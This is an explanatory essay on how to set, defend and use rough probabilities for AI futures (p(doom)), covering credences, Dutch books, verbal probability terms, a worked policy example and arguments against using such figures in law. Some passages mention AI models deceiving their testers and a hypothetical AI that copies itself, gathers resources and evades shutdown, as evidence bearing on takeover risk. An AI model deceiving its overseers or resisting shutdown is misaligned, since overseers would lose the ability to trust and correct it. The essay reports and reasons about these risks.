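# Rough Probabilities for Good and Bad AI Futures: Setting Them, Defending Them and Deciding with Them

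## What it means to give an AI future a probability

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI), make policy for it or plan a career around it often assign rough probabilities to its broad possible outcomes. A student deciding between medicine and AI safety research might put the odds at 20% bad and 80% good. An official weighing a licensing law for large AI systems might start from the same figures. The first is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about what to do with such figures. Some think everyone should state one, some would keep them out of lawmaking, some prefer to give a range or say they don't know, and some look for policies that make sense whatever the figure is. A simpler question to answer first is what the student claims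 by saying "20% bad".

### Belief and frequency

A probability can describe how often something happens. We can estimate an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash from a century of flights and crashes. We have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and Shendruk (2026) concludes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign".

The student can grant that there is no count of past cases. The 20% is a subjective probability, or credence, which measures how strongly a person believes a claim, given their evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the student thinks a bad AI future is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red, their credence is 0.2. This comparison doesn't require AI to have ended the world before. If the student would rather bet on the bad future than on the red ball, their credence is above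 0.2, whatever number they state.

One test of credences is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance should happen. Weather forecasters can check this because they predict thousands of days, even though each day happens only once. The student has only one AI future to forecast. If humanity is thriving in 2100, that will hardly refute a 20% chance of a bad outcome, since someone who gives that probability expects a good outcome four times in five. If the outcome is bad, there may be nobody left to check. Any trust the number deserves has to come from the reasons behind it or from the student's record on other questions.

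Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks and probably the most quoted source of these numbers, says much the same. Anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", he told CNN in August 2026 (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attacks Hinton's figure by arguing that coming from a scientist does not make it scientific (Geo News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*). The two men more or less agree that the number is a guess, but they disagree about whether it is worth stating publicly. Huang thinks doing so is harmful, while Hinton replies that nobody boards a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious (Infobae, 2026, *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología*).

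### Outcomes that can carry a weight

A probability needs a definite claim, and "bad" isn't one. The usual solution is to sort all possible futures into outcome classes, broad groups that a person treats as one outcome for the decision at hand, and to give each class a probability. The classes must cover every possible future without overlapping, so that each future counts exactly once. They also need a date, because "AI causes human extinction" could mean by 2030 or ever.

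In practice, the word "doom" meets none of these conditions. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), draws a useful distinction between catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and existential risks, from which humanity could never regain its full potential. By these definitions, a war that killed 800 million people but let the rest rebuild would be catastrophic, and a bloodless dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential. The definition of existential risk may also include outcomes that few people would call doom. For example, if AI systems permanently took everything beyond the solar system but left people to live well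 on Earth, a strict reader might call this an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost nearly all it could have become.

The date attached to an estimate gets lost just as easily. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* makes clear that this was his personal view and not the company's. Shendruk quotes him exactly but then restates the claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) keeps his ten years in the article but has "this decade" in the summary above it. That cuts ten years to about four. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the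 end of 2030. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 is presumably lower still, because he says that the risk from today's models is low and that he worries about later ones.

### One person, several numbers

Even careful speakers can seem to contradict themselves if listeners treat every figure they give as "the" p(doom). Fortune (2023) reported two estimates from a podcast by Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment at OpenAI. He gave perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with most humans dead. People misread the figures, so he wrote out a longer list of estimates.

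He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, in which AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. Such a takeover need not kill anyone. He gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years. These outcomes overlap, so adding their probabilities doesn't give the chance that at least one of them happens, but his sub-totals can be used to regroup them into classes that don't overlap.

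| Future | Weight | Takeover? | Most people die? | Future ruined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, most people die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takeover, most people live | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, most people die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| No takeover, most people live, future ruined some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |
| Total | 100% | 22% | 20% | 46% |

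(The second row is a subtraction, and is a little too high if some takeovers kill most people only after the ten years are up.)

Someone quoting Christiano's p(doom) could therefore fairly give 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is exactly his probability of extinction, since "most" meant more than half of humanity. AI is also not the direct cause in every row, as the 9% includes wars and terrorism during a period of very fast change. He also warned readers not to rely on the exact figures, since his answers changed from day to day, and suggested treating them as having half a significant figure.

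The 54% in the last row is the probability that none of the listed disasters happens. A future without them isn't necessarily good, which also matters for the student's "80% good."

### What the number takes for granted

The probability of an AI catastrophe by some date can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional probability is an all-things-considered figure. A conditional one assumes something, such as that someone builds advanced AI by that date, or that someone builds it and nobody takes further precautions. If a catastrophe of this kind requires advanced AI, its unconditional probability equals the probability that advanced AI arrives in time multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Someone who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and catastrophe a 40% chance if it does, has an unconditional probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Someone who is sure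 that it will arrive by then and gives catastrophe a 20% chance has the same p(doom), although the two disagree about both how likely advanced AI is to arrive and how likely catastrophe is if it does.

The precautions an estimate assumes can matter even more. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15% with the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it, and at about 50% with no effort. He added that the no-effort condition is hard to define. Companies would want products that behave, so they would make some of the effort without any policy.

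Some of the starkest claims in the debate are conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives the condition as labs building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader could accept this claim and still have a low p(doom) if they expect governments to stop the labs or the methods to change.

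Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. In September 2026 he told CNN that he had used "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express some chance of things going wrong, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports him saying that a single percentage makes the matter sound like "a roll of the dice", and that the risk is "very low" on the right paths but could be higher than the figure his interviewer cited on the wrong one.

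Amodei has a point. Suppose two officials think it equally likely that their country will and won't adopt strong precautions. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% with precautions and 35% without, while the other says 18% and 22%. Both therefore put the overall probability at 20%. But the first thinks precautions would remove 30 percentage points of risk and the second only 4, so the first has much more reason to support them. The unconditional number is the wrong one for choosing a policy that changes the odds, though it still suits someone whose choice won't change them, such as a person deciding how much to save for old age. Amodei's replacement is rather vague, because "very low" and "higher" could cover a wide range of numbers, and stating the two conditional probabilities would answer his complaint better.

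### From probabilities to a choice

The standard way to use probabilities in a decision is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the official scores a good future at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. With no new law and a 20% chance of catastrophe, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Suppose also that the licensing law would halve the chance of catastrophe but delay useful products, so that the good future is worth only 95. The expected value with the law is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5, which is higher than without it. This result depends on the scores as well as the probabilities, and the official made up both.

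Scoring futures by their value shows what "80% good" leaves out, which is how good the good futures would be. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) offers figures close to his own views. He gives humanity a better than 80% chance of getting through this century without extinction or permanent disempowerment, but if it does, he expects a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

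The 10% is open to doubt because it comes from a scale with the best feasible future at the top, on which a world like ours without its worst flaws may rank near the bottom. Someone who measures from the present would place that world much higher and get a much smaller ratio than MacAskill's. MacAskill also concedes that improving good futures may be harder than preventing disasters, so he claims only that the two are roughly comparable priorities. But even without the exact ratio, his argument shows that two classes are too few. There should be at least a third, for futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but fall far short of what they could have had. A student who cares about that difference has to divide the 80%, and may choose different work as a result.

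All of this assumes that there are probabilities to multiply. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can work out or measure the odds, as with roulette or fire insurance, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. By that standard, AI futures are a matter of Knightian uncertainty, and a credence is a number that somebody supplies without having odds to measure. One person who answered Christiano's list stretched the term by setting aside 33% for "Knightian uncertainty", meaning futures that fit none of the named categories. A catch-all category is sensible because it makes the categories cover everything, but the 33% is the same kind of probability as those given to the named categories.

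Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which model, probabilities or values to use. Legislators debating the licensing law may disagree about whether an AI takeover is possible, whether its probability is 1% or 50%, and whether a world of happy digital minds with no humans would be a loss. Even though each of them might have a definite credence, the legislature would have no agreed probability to use in its calculation. The student, who is deciding alone, can at least use 20%.

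### What public figures currently say

Lists of p(doom) figures circulate widely, and Scribner reports one figure as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These lists seldom include the outcome and time frame each person had in mind. Some recent estimates include more of this information.

| Who and when | Outcome | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, August 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | This century | Under 20% |
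| Hinton, 2025 | AI takes control from humans | None given | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Huang, September 2026 | AI destroys the world | 2030 | 0% |

Hinton appears twice because he has given similar numbers for different events. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI systems taking over and called it a "wild guess", Fortune reported. In September 2026 the BBC asked him about Hubinger's claim, and he endorsed a 10% chance that everyone dies, adding that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. That month he also gave 10 to 20% for "catastrophic harm" and called it a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang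 Playing Down Slowdown Call*. By October, Infobae was describing his 10 to 20% as the chance of extinction in the coming decades. Perhaps Hinton thinks that a takeover would nearly always end in extinction, which would make the figures consistent. More likely, he uses the number, as he says, to tell people that the danger is serious, and doesn't track which event it refers to.

Huang's 0%, which NDTV Profit also reports, refers to 2030, and Hubinger's 10% refers to the mid-2030s. The two estimates are closer than they look, since one person could give 1% for the shorter period and 10% for the longer. Under the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence could raise a credence of exactly zero, and anyone who held it should accept a bet against the event at any odds. Huang presumably means that the chance is too small to bother with.

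The people in the table are also the ones journalists seek out, and larger groups tend to give lower probabilities. Shendruk reports that in a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the highest median of any group for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 4.75%.

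## The case for stating rough weights, and a way to set them

Most people who think everyone should state a p(doom) would agree with Shendruk that it is a hunch. They argue that anyone who makes decisions about AI already relies on one, and that writing it down as a number makes it easier to check and correct. Their argument is partly about what a degree of belief is and partly about what goes wrong when people use words instead.

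### Belief as a price

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately proposed measuring the strength of a belief by what a person would stake on it. In the simple version given in the textbook chapter *Probabilism*, if you would pay at most 80p for a ticket worth £1 in the event of rain, your degree of belief in rain is 0.8.

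These prices have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the official weighing the licensing law would pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes human extinction by 2050, and another $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI permanently disempowers humanity by then but leaves people alive. She puts the chance of either outcome at 15%, so she would sell a ticket that pays $100 if either happens for $15. A bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets for $20 and buys the combined one from her for $15.

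| What happens | Prices paid and received | Her two tickets pay her | She pays the bookmaker | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | −$20 + $15 | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| Disempowerment | −$20 + $15 | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| Neither | −$20 + $15 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

She loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose prices break the rules of probability. Those rules are that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny each proved roughly the converse, that nobody can construct a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the rules. De Finetti called such prices coherent.

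As a warning about money, this is fairly weak. The official can refuse to bet. The bookmaker might also take the wrong side of all three bets, and then she would gain $5 whatever happened, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The better reading, which Ramsey and de Finetti both favored, is that she has contradicted herself. The two separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays in every possible future, yet she values them at $20 and the combined ticket at $15. That is a mistake even if no bookmaker ever turns up. (The argument does assume that she would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Someone who would buy at $5 and sell only at $40 can escape it, which is one reason some people prefer ranges.)

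A more obvious problem with bets on extinction is that nobody would be around to collect. More generally, a bet is a poor measure of belief when the person cares about the outcome for other reasons. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes Ramsey's way around this. He started with claims that the person doesn't care about and thinks as likely as not, such as the result of a coin toss. These give a scale for everything the person does care about. If someone is indifferent between keeping their present job and tossing a coin for promotion or dismissal, the value they place on the present job is halfway between the values they place on the other two. Once we have the values, we can work out the beliefs. Suppose a person is indifferent between something worth 20 for certain and a gamble worth 100 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Their credence in the claim is (20 − 0) / (100 − 0) =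 0.2.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency rules chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximizing expected value on a suitable scale, even if they have no numbers in mind. Ramsey had reached a similar view by 1929, when he wrote in *Probability and Partial Belief* that subjective probability is best understood as a consistency condition on people who act this way rather than as a psychological quantity.

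### Voting without a number

The official can refuse every ticket the bookmaker offers, but she can't avoid the licensing law, because doing nothing also has consequences. In the earlier example the law halved the chance of catastrophe but cut the value of a good future from 100 to 95. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* without the law, her options are worth:

- without the law, 100 × (1 − *p*)
- with the law, 95 × (1 − *p*/2)

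These are equal when *p* is about 9.5%, the break-even probability. If she keeps to her scores and votes no, she is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is below 9.5%. Her vote depends on a judgment about that chance, even if she tells reporters that nobody can know it.

This argument proves less than some of its defenders suggest. Her vote shows only whether she puts the probability of catastrophe above or below 9.5%, and only to someone who knows her scores. If she thought the law would lower the good future's score to 90, the break-even probability would be about 18%, and she could vote no while believing there was a 15% chance of catastrophe. She might also vote no on her party's instructions, whatever her own estimate.

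Foreign policy officials have had this argument for decades. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues against people he calls agnostics, who think that estimates about war and diplomacy are too unreliable to use. One of them is the former US defense secretary James Mattis, who wrote that it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman replies that if estimates were worthless, nobody could say that one plan had a better chance of success than another, and debating policy would be pointless. I doubt many agnostics would go that far, and Friedman grants that it is more plausible to hold that judgments this uncertain may justify a word like "unlikely" but nothing finer.

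### What words leave out

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellites was a "serious possibility" that year. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls a State Department official asking him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

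People agree more on the meaning of some probability words than others. In a CIA survey of analysts and policy staff, only about half of each group came within ten percentage points of the most common reading of "serious possibility". For "unlikely", the most common reading was 20%, and about 80% of each group came within ten points of it. But that range still runs from 10% to 30%, a threefold difference in the chance of a catastrophe.

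Misreadings like these can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the report later said that the chiefs had meant about three in ten. According to Friedman, the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it.

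Kent's remedy was to tie a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. On this scale, the 10% chance of human extinction that Hinton endorsed would be "almost certainly not". That phrase may be sensible for the lengthening of a runway, but it would badly mislead a government about extinction. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that "very unlikely" might describe people reaching Mars by 2050, but it also describes them reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. Percentages can distinguish these cases without our having to invent stronger phrases and hope that everyone ranks them alike.

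Kent began with eleven phrases and cut them to five because he thought the evidence could not justify finer distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasters' numbers into the broad categories that common phrases imply consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the benefit of precision was especially large for very rare events. This is good evidence against the milder agnostics on world politics. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the researchers could check the answers to the tournament's questions. A forecaster who can tell 10% from 15% for a coup may not be able to for an AI catastrophe in 2050.

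Numbers can also confuse people. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams whose job was to be skeptical went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman thinks the advisers didn't understand what their numbers meant or how to use them. Still, the advisers disagreed before anyone gave a number, and if those at 60% and 95% had both said "probably" instead, Obama might never have found out.

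Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes much the same argument about AI in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that lawmakers who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter but rarely say what figure they start from. He compares forecasts of these risks to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, which show what people expect and how that changes over time.

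In his own research, he and his colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the existential risk by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. But when asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%. Some of that convergence may come from the broader definition, which included disasters that killed half of humanity. Even so, the groups seem to disagree much more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it will. People arguing over whether "AI is an existential threat" without giving numbers could easily miss this.

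Numbers also let others check a forecaster's record. If someone gives each of 20 AI advances a 5% chance and ten of them happen, they can't say afterwards that they meant it loosely, as they could if they had only called the advances "unlikely". Such a poor record is at least some reason to discount what they say about AI in 2050.

Alexander argues that this applies even to an event that can happen only once. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Over many such questions, an oil trader will do better using their numbers than using others, so he sees no reason not to call those numbers probabilities. Nobody has a similar record on AI catastrophes, so there he makes a more modest claim, that a number is the clearest way to express even a lightly held opinion. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance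 of landing heads, as far as we can tell. The 50% expresses the balance between the outcomes and not how much we know about them, which anyone interested can ask about separately.

Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a number, because the result depends on how we divide up the possible futures. Equal shares for "destroyed" and "not destroyed" give 50% each, but if we split "not destroyed" into three classes, equal shares give destruction only 25%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also singles out his use of 50%. His next step is sounder. He points out that nobody has zero knowledge, because we know that most technologies don't destroy the world. So a person can start low and then ask how far AI differs from a typical technology.

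### Setting four weights

Suppose the official wants a weight for each outcome class over the next 25 years, to October 2051. She assumes that the licensing law doesn't pass, since her decision is about that law. She defines the classes by asking three questions in order.

1. Has AI killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to control their future? If so, it is an AI catastrophe.
2. If not, has AI been the main cause of at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years? If so, it is a recoverable AI disaster.
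3. If neither has happened, are most people better off than in 2026 in income, health and political freedom? If so, it is a good future, and otherwise it is a poor one.

A nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI would probably fall under "poor future", though that may seem an odd place for it. Nobody in 2051 could be certain that humanity had "permanently" lost control, so she decides to count control as lost if no government or other group of people could still shut the AI systems down.

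Next she looks for reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to give a starting frequency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. An AI catastrophe has no single obvious class, so she tries several.

| Comparison | Past record | Starting figure |
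|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | None of about 100 has ended humanity or its control of its future | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years without a nuclear war | 2% |
| Meeting a more capable species | Every human species except ours has died out | 20% |

The 1% comes from a rule of Laplace's, which keeps a clean record from implying that the danger is zero. After *n* cases without a disaster, the rule puts the chance of one in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/102. Applied to years, it gives a 23% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 25 years. The official guesses that one such war in ten would ruin humanity permanently, so she gets about 2%. The record of other human species, taken at face value, would suggest a figure near 100%. She cuts it to 20% because they disappeared over thousands of years and hadn't designed their competitors, though the size of the cut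 is mostly her own judgment. She then averages the three figures and gets about 8%.

Now she adjusts for evidence specific to AI. She has read that AI models sometimes deceive the people testing them, and she thinks such findings are twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should double her odds. An 8% chance is odds of 8 to 92, and doubling them gives 16 to 92, or about 15%. (She could instead break the catastrophe into a chain of steps and estimate each one, but that has problems of its own.)

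She has less evidence for the other classes. In the forecasting tournament that Karger helped run in 2022, experts gave a 20% chance that some event would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a short period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, gave 9%. If the danger were the same every year, these figures would come to about 7% and 3% over 25 years. They cover every cause and include extinction, so a recoverable AI disaster should get less. She nevertheless picks 5%, because she expects AI to make it easier to engineer pandemics. Living standards have risen over most 25-year periods in recent history, so she gives a good future 55%. She gives a poor one 35%, more or less by feel.

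To check whether she believes the 15%, she compares it with a bet of known odds. She imagines that a referee who knows the future will announce tomorrow whether it includes an AI catastrophe, so that she could collect her winnings. For the same prize, she can bet either that the referee will announce a catastrophe or that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. With 5 red balls she would rather bet on the catastrophe, and with 30 on the draw. Between 10 and 20 she finds it hard to choose, so she keeps 15%. If she had preferred the draw even with 5 red balls, she should have gone back to find the step in her reasoning that she didn't really accept.

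Her weights now add up to 110%. This is the same kind of mistake as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplest Dutch book, where a person pays $1.02 for two tickets that together always pay $1. To fix this, she could shrink every weight in proportion. But she has thought harder about the disasters than about the other futures, so she cuts the good and poor futures by five percentage points each instead.

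| Class, by October 2051 | First attempt | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 15% | 15% |
| Recoverable AI disaster | 5% | 5% |
| Poor future | 35% | 30% |
| Good future | 55% | 50% |
| Total | 110% | 100% |

Her probabilities for different dates must also be consistent. If the danger is the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years implies a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). For 15% over 25 years, this is about 0.65% a year. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe is 6% in the first ten years and 38% by the end of 2100, and she can ask whether she believes those figures. Suppose she had told a colleague that the chance by 2100 was 20%. Both estimates can be right only if the danger falls to about 0.12% a year after 2051, less than a fifth of its earlier level. If she thinks humanity will have solved the problem by then, she should say so. A figure below 15% for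 2100 would contradict her 25-year estimate, since a permanent catastrophe by 2051 is also one by 2100.

Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. She gives a 20% chance that the United States and China will agree on verified limits to AI development by 2031, and says an agreement would lower her weight on catastrophe to 5%. Her current 15% has to be the probability-weighted average of her possible later weights, so if there is no agreement she should go up to 17.5% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 15%). People often say that good news would reassure them but forget that its absence should worry them more.

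The same arithmetic can show that a weight is too low. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they say would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The cyberattack scenario alone then contributes a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times their total. Karger's skeptics pass this test. They gave about a 1% chance that independent testers would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and said that this would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That scenario contributes 0.01%, well within their total.

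### Defending a weight

If a colleague asks the official to defend her 15%, she should state the outcome, the date and the assumption that the law doesn't pass, and then say which judgments the number depends on most. Nearly all of the 15% comes from the comparison with other human species. Without that comparison she would start at 1.5%, and doubling the odds would bring her only to 3%. The break-even probability for the law was 9.5%, so her vote depends on whether extinct human species are a good guide to AI. A colleague can argue with her about that, which is hard to do with a bare "15%".

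She should also say how firmly she holds the number, including that she had trouble choosing between 10 and 20 red balls and that the 20% in her table was largely a matter of taste. Karger concedes that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and that analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a judgment are easier to use. He also admits that researchers don't yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. Even Friedman and colleagues, who have some of the best evidence for precise numbers, recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions rather than replacing the descriptions.

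None of these checks can show that 15% is correct. Suppose the colleague gives an AI catastrophe 0.015%, a recoverable disaster 5%, a poor future 35% and a good future 59.985%. These weights also sum to 100%, and his dates can be as consistent as hers. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against either of them, although they differ by a factor of 1,000 on the outcome that matters most. Friedman writes that people can use decision theory to work out how to act consistently with their beliefs, but not how to form those beliefs.

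New evidence may not bring them much closer either. If they agree that each new finding doubles the odds, the ratio between their odds will stay the same. The colleague would need about ten such findings to reach the official's current odds. In the meantime, if he accepts her scores for the possible futures, he should vote against the licensing law and she should vote for it.

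## The case against using these numbers in public policy

If the official votes for the licensing law, some developers will no longer be free to build what they like, and one may ask her why. If she answers honestly, she will say she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, largely because every human species except ours has died out. The developer may think the comparison is silly, and she can't show him that he is wrong.

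Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments shouldn't restrict anyone based on probabilities like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a government needs to be able to justify its estimate to a skeptic, and that nobody can do so for any particular estimate of extinction risk from AI. They don't object to giving unique events a probability, and they largely agree with Alexander's defense of the practice.

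### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a premise of liberal political philosophy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation, since anyone can ignore them. But developers have to obey a licensing law, so the official responsible for it has to explain the forecast behind it, which she can do only if the forecaster has explained it to her. This matters most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the release of open models, AI systems that anyone can download and modify. People who would benefit from those models would have to give them up to prevent a disaster that might never have happened.

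The premise doesn't apply to the student's 20%, because a student choosing between medicine and AI safety restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They also think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of AI ability or effects on the economy. Forecasters can build a track record on such questions, and preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than stopping a company from building something.

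Even a sound milestone forecast may be of little use. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought a government could learn very little from it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

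Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that lawmakers take in the numbers they hear. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, the same as the official's. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But as with Obama's advisers, the misunderstanding was visible because Khan had given a number.

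*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, adds that a cost-benefit calculation has no obvious place for the wrong a government does when it restricts people without good reasons. The official's calculation left this wrong out, since she lowered the value of the good future from 100 to 95 only because useful products would arrive late. They also claim that the premise matters politically. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was overstepping its authority. That is an impression of people who roughly share their views, and it doesn't show that those people were right.

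The premise also barely covers the people who would have to live with the risk. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is as skeptical of the forecasts as Narayanan and Kapoor are. They are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes, as quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). But she compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, because many of them are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. One of those other people could ask the official why she voted *against* the law. If reasonable people can reject a 15% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, they can also reject the view that the chance is too small to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that liberal states have always demanded more justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. That is true, but states do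 restrict people who impose serious risks on others, and the dispute is over whether AI developers do so.

### Asteroids and AI

To convince a skeptic, a forecaster can appeal to similar past cases, to a reliable theory or to her own record. For asteroids, past cases and theory together give an estimate that a skeptic can check step by step. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, then give the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The chance of a catastrophe is the frequency of impacts above that energy.

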